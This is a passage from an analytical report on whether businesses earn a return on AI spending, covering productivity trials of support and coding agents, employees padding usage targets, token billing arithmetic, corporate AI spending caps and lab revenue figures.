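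Chats became 3.2% shorter on average, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. The effect was small partly because only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the agent. Those chats became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The other chats became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose slightly, apparently because workers could give them more attention.

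The agent finished only 35% of its chats without help. Wang and colleagues matched these with similar chats handled by people and found that the agent's were 65% shorter. But when the agent called in a worker because a customer was already frustrated, the chat took 41% longer than a similar one handled by a person throughout. The chats that went wrong were not a random sample, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. Still, they suggest that a company's gain depends heavily on how often its agent fails and how soon someone steps in.

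The best-known earlier study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), found a larger gain from a simpler tool. It followed 5,172 customer support workers at a business software company as the company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies that workers could use or ignore, according to Quartz. Productivity rose by about 15%, mostly because novices improved. AI Native Landscape reported that workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who did not. A company with mostly experienced staff might therefore gain much less than 15%.

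### From seconds saved to a return

Wang and colleagues do not estimate Alibaba's ROI, but their figures allow a rough calculation of the time saved. The average chat lasted 462 seconds, so a 3.2% cut saves about 15 seconds per chat, or 4.1 hours over 1,000 chats. Because workers handled about three chats at once, that saves only about 1.3 hours of a worker's time.

Suppose an hour of work costs $6. The time saved is then worth about $7.85. The agent handles 58 of the 1,000 chats, and if each costs 5 cents in tokens, the AI bill is $2.90:

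ROI = (7.85 − 2.90) / 2.90 ≈ 170%

If each chat costs 20 cents, the bill is $11.60 and the ROI is −32%. The company breaks even at about 14 cents per chat. The wage and token prices are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the costs of building the agent and losing any customers it annoys.

It also assumes that the company can turn the saved time into money. Alibaba paid these workers per chat, whether or not the AI did the work, so shorter chats did not directly reduce its wage costs. The workers could earn more by fitting more chats into a shift. To profit, Alibaba would have had to lower the rate or benefit in some other way, such as keeping customers by answering them sooner.

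### Coding agents

The largest recent gains come from software. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's use of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. They counted merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that engineers add to the product after a reviewer approves them.

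Engineers chose whether to use the agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied those who were using one in the second week of January. They used the output of engineers who never used either tool to estimate how many pull requests this group would have merged without an agent. Over the next 16 weeks, the group merged 24% more than that estimate (confidence interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain did not clearly fade. When the researchers reran the analysis with a false start date in October 2025, they found no effect, which makes it less likely that the users' output was already growing faster than that of the non-users.

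Engineers at Microsoft had been able to use other AI tools for years, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents, not from AI as a whole. An engineer can raise the number of merged changes by splitting one change into two, and a merged change may be worth very little. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI tools.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, including agents that work unsupervised, saved 180% more sets of changes but released only 30% more finished software. Chen and Stratton found a similar gap in their staggered study of AI coding tools. A 30% increase in releases is still large, but Demirer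 and colleagues found no increase in total use of new apps in four app marketplaces.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Before agents became common, the companies gave some developers an assistant that suggests code completions. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks than those without it. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the data are consistent with a gain of anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

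### The developers who slowed down

The most famous result in the other direction comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Between February and June 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, so each developer did some tasks each way.

In an update on its research, METR (2026) restated its earlier finding that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR had also found that developers' estimates of how much AI sped them up could be quite unreliable, which is a reason to prefer trials to surveys on this question.

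In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Those ten now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers finished 4% faster. But both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for the returning developers ran from 38% faster to 9% slower.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. A trial that misses such tasks will underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. It thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much.

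A reanalysis of the second trial suggests that the developers had some idea where AI would help. The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected to finish much faster with AI. The developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI. If the pattern is real, they had learned something useful about the technology, contrary to Hock Tan's arcade comparison.

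### Office tools and usage targets

Much of the AI that companies buy is an assistant inside programs like Word and Outlook, rather than an agent or a coding tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot in which half of 7,137 workers across several industries got access. The researchers set out to study how the tool changes people's work patterns, not what their employers earn from it.

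*Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) compared people at several multinational companies before and after they started using AI, without randomising them. Those who used it more than 100 times in 20 weeks performed 21% more actions in programs for creating content, such as Word, and 7% more in communication programs. These increases are evidence of more activity but not necessarily more output, since an employee who writes needlessly long reports will also perform more actions.

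The gap between activity and output can grow much wider when employees game usage targets. A large medical device company required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that employees' monthly query counts bunched at 200, and that 31% of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. Padding usage this way is a form of tokenmaxxing, or using as many AI tokens as possible, often because an employer treats high usage as a sign of productivity.

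The company then revised its incentives and halved the target to 100, introducing the changes in one group of branches at a time. Gong and colleagues used the staggered timing to estimate the effect. Queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of the drop came from repeated and off-task queries. Useful queries hardly changed, while monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

This trial is the best experimental support for Hock Tan's claim that companies are "wasting money, spending tokens". The company was paying for queries that didn't benefit it, and meeting the target seems to have taken time away from selling. The trial doesn't show that AI itself lowered sales, because employees kept the assistant and went on using it for work. Managers also noticed the problem and fixed it.

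### Trials that measured sales

Trials that measure sales are a better guide to returns than trials that measure time. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised trials at a large online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024, five of which measured sales. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

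| Use of AI | What the comparison group got | Change in sales | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message saying no service was available | +16.3% | 5.0% to 27.6% |
| Interpreting and translating searches | Basic translation | +2.9% | 0.1% to 5.7% |
| Writing product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, or none | +2.1% | 0.4% to 3.8% |
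| Writing marketing messages | Human-written messages | +1.6% | −4.8% to 8.0% |
| Rewriting titles of Google ads | Human-written titles | −4.5% | −12.3% to 3.3% |

The retailer's human agents served only customers who had already bought something, so shoppers who were still deciding had nobody to answer their questions. Without the chatbot, about 60 in every 1,000 of these shoppers bought something. With it, about 74 did, and they spent about as much each as buyers in the comparison group. The retailer sold more with the same staff and prices, so its sales per employee rose although no employee worked faster.

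Part of that gain came from offering any answer at all. When Fang and colleagues compared the chatbot with human agents, sales were 3.7% higher with the chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But matching human agents would still be a good result for the retailer if the chatbot costs less.

The chatbot brought in $274 in extra sales for every 1,000 customers who asked a question, but only part of that is profit. If the retailer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar after paying for the goods and delivery, it gains about $55, so the chatbot pays for itself only if it costs less than about 5.5 cents per customer who asks a question. Fang and colleagues had no data on costs and did not estimate an ROI.

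They do estimate that the four uses with positive results together add about $5 in sales per customer a year. That is probably too high for the retailer's customers as a whole. About half comes from better search, which the retailer tested in Arabic, Japanese and Polish because its existing translation served those languages poorly. Customers searching in English may have less to gain.

After the trials, the retailer expanded its use of AI from about 50 million requests a day in mid-2024 to more than a billion a day by mid-2025. Fang and colleagues regard this as consistent with returns that exceed the costs, but rising use does not prove a return. One of the researchers worked for the retailer during the project, and two were consultants to it.

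### Learning where to use AI

One trial, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), randomised companies instead of workers or customers. It split 515 fast-growing startups into two groups, and all received AI credits, access to leading models and technical training. One group also studied cases of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the other attended workshops on general business practice, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*. Because both groups had AI, the trial tested the value of knowing where to use it.

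The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the others and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high, and their demand for labour did not change. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so a typical one probably gained far less than the average. Doubling revenue is also easier for a new firm than for an established one. One startup in the study went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

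This is strong evidence that understanding AI can be worth paying for, which Hock Tan's arcade comparison leaves out. But the startups learned from other firms' successes, and a company experimenting on its own may learn more slowly. The result also partly supports his criticism, because startups with the same tools and training earned much less when they didn't know where to apply the tools.

Employees may learn less from using AI than their work suggests. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues) reports a randomised trial with 573 consultants, some of whom used ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT did better on all three tasks, but afterwards, without it, they answered technical questions no better than the others. Their employer could still have learned that consultants can do some data science with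 AI's help.

### Short trials and old models

Most of the large randomised trials tested models that companies have since replaced. Wang and colleagues published their results in May 2026, 21 months after the trial. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes another Alibaba trial, in which 5,940 new customer service workers took part for four weeks in early 2024. Newer models would probably do better at the same tasks. The Microsoft study is more up to date, but it wasn't randomised.

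Short trials can also overstate the gains, because employees may try harder with a new tool for a few weeks, or understate them, because employees may need months to learn to use it well. Alibaba gave both of its AI systems to all the workers the day after each trial ended, so no comparison group remained to show whether the gains lasted. The speed of these rollouts also suggests that the company may have decided before anyone had analysed the full results. If so, the trials did little to inform that decision, however useful they are to outsiders.

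The companies and tasks in these trials are also unusual. Alibaba and Microsoft have engineers who can connect AI to their systems, while a typical company has to buy that help. Managers at the online retailer picked the uses they considered most promising. An average of such trials probably overstates what a company would gain by simply giving every employee an account.

### What "not necessarily" leaves open

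Taken literally, Hock Tan's remark is correct. A single failure is enough to show that AI does not necessarily raise productivity, and METR's first trial is a clear example. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports a less obvious failure, from a randomised trial with 128 employees of an industrial multinational. AI made them faster at every task and improved the quality of their work when they had to create or present knowledge. But it lowered quality when they had to acquire knowledge, which an employer measuring only speed would have missed.

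The choice of measure also matters in software. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 measures related to productivity. A single study typically used only five. They concluded that the assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't yet allow a simple answer that holds everywhere.

But most of these trials contradict Hock Tan if he meant that AI generally fails to raise productivity. Customer service workers, programmers and an online shop all produced more with it, often using models much weaker than those of October 2026. The trials can't show how many companies get a return, because most of them compare workers or customers, not companies. But they make it unlikely that companies without a return just bought a technology that doesn't work.

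Which AI tool a company tries first may matter a great deal. The retailer's technical team built both the chatbot and the tool for rewriting ad titles, and tested them within a few months of each other. If the retailer had tried only the ad-title tool, it would have found no return and might well have agreed with Hock Tan.

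## What AI bills and spending limits show

Most of the trials measured what people did with AI but not what the AI cost. A company's spending records show what it paid for tokens, though not what it gained from them. These records are still the most direct evidence on Hock Tan's claim about "wasting money, spending tokens", because a company that thinks its tokens are useless can stop buying them.

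### How a token bill forms

A token bill is the product of three numbers:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Providers charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. An employee who gives it 2,000 tokens of background and gets a 500-token answer spends 1.8 cents.

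An agent costs far more, because at each step it may send the model the full record of the task so far. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and takes 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the record, including 500 written by the model. In total, the model reads 3.45 million tokens and writes 25,000, which costs $14.30, about 800 times as much as the question. Doubling the steps to 100 would more than triple the cost, to $48.60, because the record grows with each step.

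Some of this cost is avoidable. If the agent sent only its starting material and the latest step, the 50-step task would cost about $4.90. A company can therefore waste two-thirds of its tokens on a task that was well worth doing. Techgoondu's *As tokenmaxxing hits a wall, Asean businesses rethink AI spend* (2026) also criticizes agents that re-send text they no longer need, though the software company Elastic, which sells a remedy, sponsored the article. Providers reduce some of the cost by charging less for text the model has already read.

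Bills can also rise despite the rapid price falls that Epoch AI measured. Suppose a task uses 100,000 tokens at $10 per million, so it costs $1. The price then halves, and the company switches to an agent that uses ten times as many tokens. The task now costs $5. If employees also give the agent four times as many tasks, the bill is 20 times the original. The higher bill may still be worth paying if the old tool saved ten minutes per task and the agent saves two hours.

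Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* cites a Wall Street Journal report that only 11% of nearly 400 businesses could accurately forecast their AI spending. A company that exceeds its budget may simply have underestimated how many tokens its agents would use.

### Rewards for using tokens

Some employers increased their bills by encouraging employees to use as much AI as possible. According to ITPro, Amazon and Meta had leaderboards to encourage AI use, and both have reportedly removed them to stop "tokenmaxxing", or maximizing token use. One Meta usage dashboard, which employees nicknamed "Claudeonomics", recorded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Claude太贵了！微软砍掉超三成预算，Meta用户直接腰斩* (2026). Even at an average of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $60 million.

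Heavy use is a reasonable sign of useful work as long as nobody is rewarded for it, because people have little reason to send a model pointless requests. A manager who ranks people by usage gives them a reason. Suppose two engineers fix the same fault with the agent described above. One trims the record and spends $4.90, while the other doesn't bother and spends $14.30. A leaderboard of token use would rank the second engineer first.

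Agents also make it easier to pad usage. Employees at the medical device company that required 200 queries a month had to send each pointless query themselves, but an engineer with an agent can use millions of tokens with one instruction.

Large overspending doesn't always involve tokenmaxxing. ITPro reports that Uber used up its AI budget in four months and then capped employees at $1,500 a month in tokens. If that was an annual budget, Uber was spending three times as fast as planned, but its employees may have been doing useful work. ITPro also mentions a company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude by accident because it had set no limits. ITPro doesn't name the company or explain what it used the tokens for, so the story is weak evidence of anything except poor controls.

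### How common the waste was

The medical device company is the only one where anyone measured the padding, which Gong and colleagues put at 31% of queries. Nobody has published a similar figure for Meta or Amazon, so the share of tokens that employees wasted there is unknown.

Some Microsoft employees shared their AI spending in an internal spreadsheet about pay. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* reports a median of about $300 a month among roughly 350 people. One person in a division that works with customers and partners reported spending $28,000 in 28 days, while the division's median was $134. The figures come from volunteers, who are a very small share of Microsoft's more than 223,000 employees, and TechRadar says the $28,000 could be a mistake.

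If the figure is real, a few people could account for much of a company's bill. For example, when 99 people spend $300 each and one spends $28,000, that one person accounts for almost half the total. Such a company could find most of its possible waste by checking a few accounts.

Spending also varies widely between companies. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, tracks what American businesses pay for AI. Kanchwala reports that in July 2026 the median company spent $11.95 per employee, while the top 1% of companies spent a median of $7,400. At the median company, an employee whose time costs $40 an hour would need to save only 18 minutes a month to cover that spending. The median may include companies that spent nothing, in which case a typical buyer spends more. Ramp's customers may also differ from American companies in general.

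These figures make it unlikely that tokenmaxxing on Meta's scale is common. Most companies could be wasting what they spend, as Hock Tan said, but at $12 per employee the waste on tokens would be very small. Only a small minority of companies have very large bills, and the best-documented of those bills are from technology companies that make AI tools.

### Accenture's $29 a month

Three days after the Singapore panel, the technology news site 404 Media reported that the consulting firm Accenture would pay only $29 a month per person for Claude. Cox (2026), in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*, quoted an internal announcement of rules that took effect on 1 October. Nusca listed this as a spending limit in the same newsletter that carried Hock Tan's remarks.

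The $29 is the amount Accenture funds centrally, and an employee who uses more has to find a project or team to cover the rest. Employees with a premium account get $250 of tokens a week, or about $1,080 a month. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) quotes Accenture telling Forbes that reports of a "firm limit" were incorrect. Accenture has an interest in playing down the story, since it advises clients on AI and is a partner of Anthropic, which announced in 2025 that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). But the announcement that Cox quoted supports Accenture's account.

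Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month. One of them was using Claude Code to build and test an AI product for several clients, which could easily be worth the money. Under the new rules, someone who runs a project has to agree that the spending is worthwhile.

When head office pays for everything, an employee loses nothing by running a task that costs $5 and is worth $2. A manager whose project has to pay would refuse that task but would still spend $5 on one worth $50. Accenture can therefore cut some poor uses without identifying them in advance. The rule may also stop some good uses. A tool that costs $1,000 and saves each of five projects $400 is worth building, but no project would pay for it alone.

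According to ITPro, leaked meeting notes suggest that Accenture already wanted employees to stop using AI for unnecessary tasks but still wanted engineers to have plenty of tokens.

### Microsoft and Meta

The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* first reported the largest cutbacks. Microsoft executives had expected the company to spend at least $1 billion this year on its own use of Claude, but have since cut that budget by more than a third, according to 新浪财经's *微软将内部Claude 使用支出削减三分之一* (2026).

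Microsoft cut its planned spending, so its actual spending may still have grown. If it was spending $400 million a year when executives made the forecast, the new budget of $650 million would still allow an increase of more than 60%.

According to the same report, Microsoft's cloud and AI division cut its AI allowance for most uses from $100,000 per employee a month to about $10,000. Spending probably fell by far less than 90%, because few employees can have come close to either limit. The division has more than 60,000 employees, so if all of them had used their full allowance, the bill would have been over $6 billion a month under the old limit and about $600 million under the new one.

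Microsoft gave Claude Code to thousands of engineers in one division in December 2025, and their token use doubled in the first few months, 新智元 reports. The tool cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer a month. By May 2026 Microsoft had cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, considered Anthropic's products extremely expensive. Moore (2026) reported in *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* that Microsoft had introduced new token limits by early August. The headline comes from a memo by Jay Parikh, a Microsoft executive, who wanted employees to concentrate on results for customers and the business.

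At Meta, the number of employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 to 30,000. 鲍's *Meta、微软设法减少员工对Claude依赖* reports that Meta laid off about 10% of its roughly 78,000 employees in the spring. Even if everyone laid off had used Claude Code, that would explain only about a quarter of the fall. The number fell mainly because Meta had built replacements. More than 30,000 employees now use its internal coding tool, MetaCode, and over 6,000 use Muse Code, which Meta is also testing with outside customers.

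Neither Microsoft nor Meta gave up on AI for programming. Microsoft steered its engineers towards its own GitHub Copilot, although a spokesperson said they could still choose other models. Both companies sell or plan to sell rivals to Claude Code and would like their own engineers to use them, regardless of the return Claude gave. They also saved less than the fall in their Claude bills, because they have to pay for the computing that runs the replacements.

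Meta still spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days, according to IT之家's *消息称Meta和微软要求员工减少使用Claude，多用自家AI节省成本* (2026), or about $3,500 for each remaining user. If an engineer costs Meta $25,000 a month, Claude Code would have to make each one about 14% more productive to pay for itself. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a 24% rise in merged code changes at Microsoft, so a gain of that size is plausible if the extra changes are worth having. At $500 to $2,000 per engineer a month, the break-even gain is only 2% to 8%. An engineer who spends $28,000 a month on AI would have to more than double their output to break even.

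### Cheaper models

A company can also cut its bill without using fewer tokens. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 costs a fifth as much per token as its Fable 5.1, according to Sacra. A company that moves 80% of its work from Fable to Sonnet cuts its bill by 64%, provided Sonnet needs no more tokens for the same tasks. Techgoondu recommends using software to send routine jobs, such as sorting and summarising documents, to smaller models and keep the expensive ones for harder work.

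Other companies use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. American providers rent out a later version, Kimi K3, so a company doesn't need its own servers to use it.

A customer may leave an AI lab for reasons unrelated to its return on AI, and keep buying AI from another lab. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

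### Does a limit mean the money was wasted?

When a company limits AI spending, its managers have usually decided that the last dollars were not worth it, though the earlier dollars may have been very well spent. Suppose an employee's first $300 of tokens each month saves the company $1,500, and the next $700 saves only $400. The company spends $1,000 and saves $1,900, an ROI of 90%, but a $300 cap would leave it $300 a month better off. It is wasting some money while earning a good return overall, so evidence of waste does not by itself support the claim that most companies get no return.

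The best way to tell whether a limit removed waste is to see what happened to the work afterwards.

| Company | Change | What happened to AI use | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device company | Halved its target for queries | Fell 30%, mostly padding, while sales rose | It had been paying for useless queries |
| Meta | Halved the number of Claude Code users | Many employees use its own tools | It changed supplier |
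| Microsoft | Cut planned Claude spending by over a third | Total use not reported | It wanted lower costs and more use of its own tools |
| Accenture | Charged use above $29 a month to projects | Not reported | It wanted project managers to judge the value |
| Uber | Capped tokens at $1,500 a month | Not reported | It had exceeded its budget |

Only the medical device company's results clearly show that much of the earlier use was worthless. Uber's limit is the hardest to interpret, because a flat cap applies equally to an engineer who wastes $2,000 on AI and one who uses the same amount to earn the company $10,000. Still, a limit as high as $1,500 a month suggests that Uber considers the tool useful.

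The cutbacks also count against Hock Tan's claim that companies learn nothing. Microsoft began reducing its use of Claude Code five months before he spoke. Its executives can now see how much AI each employee uses every day and which models they choose in GitHub Copilot, according to 新浪财经. This lets Microsoft compare the cost of different models, though it would also need to track the quality of the work to know which is better value.

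Some of these lessons probably cost too much. A company could learn how fast agents use tokens, or how employees respond to a leaderboard, by running a one-month trial in one department. If it learns the same thing by overspending across the whole company, most of the extra money is wasted.

### What the labs' sales suggest

If most customers concluded that AI was useless, the labs' sales would eventually suffer. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Flat revenue would be consistent with businesses cutting back, but OpenAI also has a huge consumer business, and Sacra reports that OpenAI has cut prices aggressively for developers. Revenue would stay the same if prices fell by 30% and customers used 43% more tokens.

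Anthropic's sales are a better guide to business customers, and they are still growing quickly. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, up 47% from the previous quarter. Growth had slowed sharply from 144% the quarter before. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, but growth would have been only about 52% without them.

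The slowdown came as Microsoft and Meta were cutting back, though there are other explanations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes it mainly to stronger competition from OpenAI and disappointing Claude models, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer quarter. Customers who switch to OpenAI for a better model still think AI is worth buying.

Anthropic's other customers more than made up for any cutback by its largest ones. Customers outside the top five supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue, or about $13.4 billion, according to Sacra. That is more than all its customers paid in the second quarter. Some earlier reports, including 鲍's, attributed about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue to two customers. According to Sacra's figures, which draw on the later filing, the five largest together supplied about that share in the first nine months of 2026,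 and none supplied more than 10%.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, but its adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations, was 15%. The margin doesn't measure what customers earn by using Anthropic's tokens. But if Anthropic were selling tokens far below cost, customers' returns might vanish once it raised prices, and the positive adjusted margin makes that less likely.

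### Repeat customers

Sacra's profile gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%. This measure usually divides what a company's customers from a year ago pay now by what they paid then, so Anthropic's existing customers were paying about nine times as much as a year earlier.

Companies were also fairly free to stop spending. IT之家 reports that most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term agreement with it, and that 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges rather than subscriptions. By the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than Anthropic's revenue in the previous three months. When customers pay by the token, their bills grow only if they keep using the product, whereas a company locked into a three-year contract might keep paying for something it regrets.

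Still, retention measures revenue rather than the number of customers who stay. Suppose ten companies each paid $100 last year. If nine have since left and the tenth now pays $9,000, retention is 900%. Anthropic's revenue is concentrated in a similar way, if less extremely. About 11,900 customers that each paid at least $100,000 over 12 months supplied 74% of its revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. Roughly 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, about $230 each. Rapid growth among the large customers could hide disappointment among many small companies, which matters for a claim about "most companies".

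A repeat purchase also doesn't prove that the buyer profited. The person who renews the contract may never have measured the return, or may renew because competitors use AI or employees like it. Tokenmaxxing also raises a lab's revenue and retention. Repeat purchases are good evidence that customers believe AI is worth paying for. That belief is more convincing when they pay from a budget that someone checks, as Accenture's project managers now do.

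### How much revenue comes from pilots

Hock Tan reportedly said that pilots account for a sizable part of the labs' revenue from businesses. Anthropic's published figures can't directly confirm this because they break down revenue by customer size and type of charge but don't separate pilots from regular use.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from new customers. Anthropic's customers paid it $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If those customers were paying nine times as much a year later, they supplied about $12.6 billion of the $17 billion it earned in the third quarter of 2026. Customers who had joined within the year would have supplied the remaining quarter or so. The estimate assumes that Sacra's 900% figure covers all customers and compares those two quarters, but Sacra does not specify either.

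Companies trying Claude for the first time therefore probably account for a minority of Anthropic's revenue. But a company that has bought tokens for two years can still be running pilots, and a large one may have dozens. To find out how much it earns from pilots, Anthropic would have to ask its customers which projects have reached regular use.

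## Whether gains appear in firm records and national statistics

Anthropic's sales show what its customers paid for tokens, but any profit from using those tokens would appear in the customers' own accounts. Company accounts, payroll records and national statistics record sales, wages and output rather than opinions of AI. So far these records show much smaller gains than the best trials did, partly because a worker can gain from AI without the employer earning anything from it.

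### How a worker's gain can disappear before it reaches profit

An employer profits from saved time only if it can sell more or spend less. A worker who saves 3% of a 40-hour week gains about 14 minutes a day, which is easily lost. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a survey of 25,000 Danish workers from late 2024. About 85% of those who used chatbots said they put the saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. But the other tasks may not bring in any sales or save the employer from hiring someone.

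AI also creates work. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some teachers now spend time detecting homework that pupils wrote with AI. Chatbots created extra work even for 10% of the teachers who had never used one.

A slow step elsewhere in the process can also cancel a gain. If an insurer's staff write claim reports twice as fast but its one medical assessor can approve only 40 a day, the insurer still settles 40 claims a day.

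Competition can pass the gains from AI to customers through lower prices. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026), a review of 44 studies of AI in firms, argues that a standard customer-facing tool gives a firm no advantage because its rivals can buy the same one. If they all cut prices by as much as they save, their profits stay the same. A firm without the tool would have to match those prices without the savings, so the tool can be worth buying even if it doesn't raise profits.

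Finally, the cost of AI can cancel out any remaining gain. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff who cost it $100,000 each a year, and AI saves 3% of their time, or about 14 minutes a day each. That time is worth $3 million a year. If a quarter of it becomes useful output, the firm gains $750,000. AI at $100 a month per person costs $1.2 million a year, so the firm loses $450,000, an ROI of −37.5%. With the same time saved, the firm would break even if 40% of it became useful output, and its ROI would be 150% if all of it did.

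The 3% figure is realistic for early chatbots. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the Danish study, reports an average time saving of 3%.

### What Danish pay records showed

Firms that adopt AI early tend to differ from other firms in ways that also affect profit. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked OpenAI's business accounts to the finances of American public companies and found that ChatGPT Enterprise customers were larger and more valuable than other companies and spent more heavily on research. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore credit AI with advantages the customers already had.

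Humlum and Vestergaard dealt with this by comparing changes instead of levels. They linked responses to their survey with government records of pay and hours, and tested whether either had changed differently for chatbot users than for similar non-users since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The 2025 version covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. It found no significant effect on pay or hours in any occupation, and its confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The 2026 revision reached the same conclusion but ruled out only effects larger than 2%.

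The revision also shows that users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than comparable non-users without such encouragement, but that gap predated ChatGPT, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Even workers who reported saving more than an hour a day had seen no extra rise in pay.

This is strong evidence about wages but much weaker evidence about returns, because an employer could keep the whole gain from AI and leave pay unchanged. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check profits because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022.

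One of their findings bears on Hock Tan's claim about learning. Chatbot users had become more likely than non-users to change occupation, often moving into better-paid work where chatbots were more relevant. Those who moved had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes. People often change occupation for better pay, so AI may account for little of the difference. But if chatbots helped them learn the new work, some of the benefit of an employer's AI spending left with the employee.

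### Company accounts in 2026 studies

The strongest evidence of a gain is *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. It estimates that adopting AI raises a European firm's labour productivity by 4%, with no loss of jobs in the short run.

Aldasoro and colleagues assigned each European firm the AI adoption rate of similar American firms to separate the effect of AI from that of good management. A well-run machinery maker in Italy would get the same rate as a badly run one of the same type, because neither firm's managers can influence adoption by American firms. The method can still give a wrong estimate if the types of firm suited to AI were growing faster for some other reason.

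The 4% is also an increase in output per worker, not a return on investment. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute it to capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment or software. Suppose annual output per worker rises from $100,000 to $104,000, but the firm needs another $30,000 of equipment per worker, which costs 15% a year to finance and replace. The firm spends $4,500 a year to gain $4,000, so it is $500 worse off per worker.

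The benefits went mainly to medium and large firms. Most companies are small, so an average of 4% does not mean that most firms gained.

Canadian data suggest that much of the apparent gain belongs to the kind of firm that buys AI. Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) compares adopters with other firms in three steps:

| What the comparison allows for | Adopters' lead in labour productivity |
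|---|---|
| Industry, size, age and similar characteristics | 16.8% |
| Also productivity before adopting AI | 10.2% |
| Also research, cloud computing, data analytics, robotics and staff training | 5.1%, not statistically significant |

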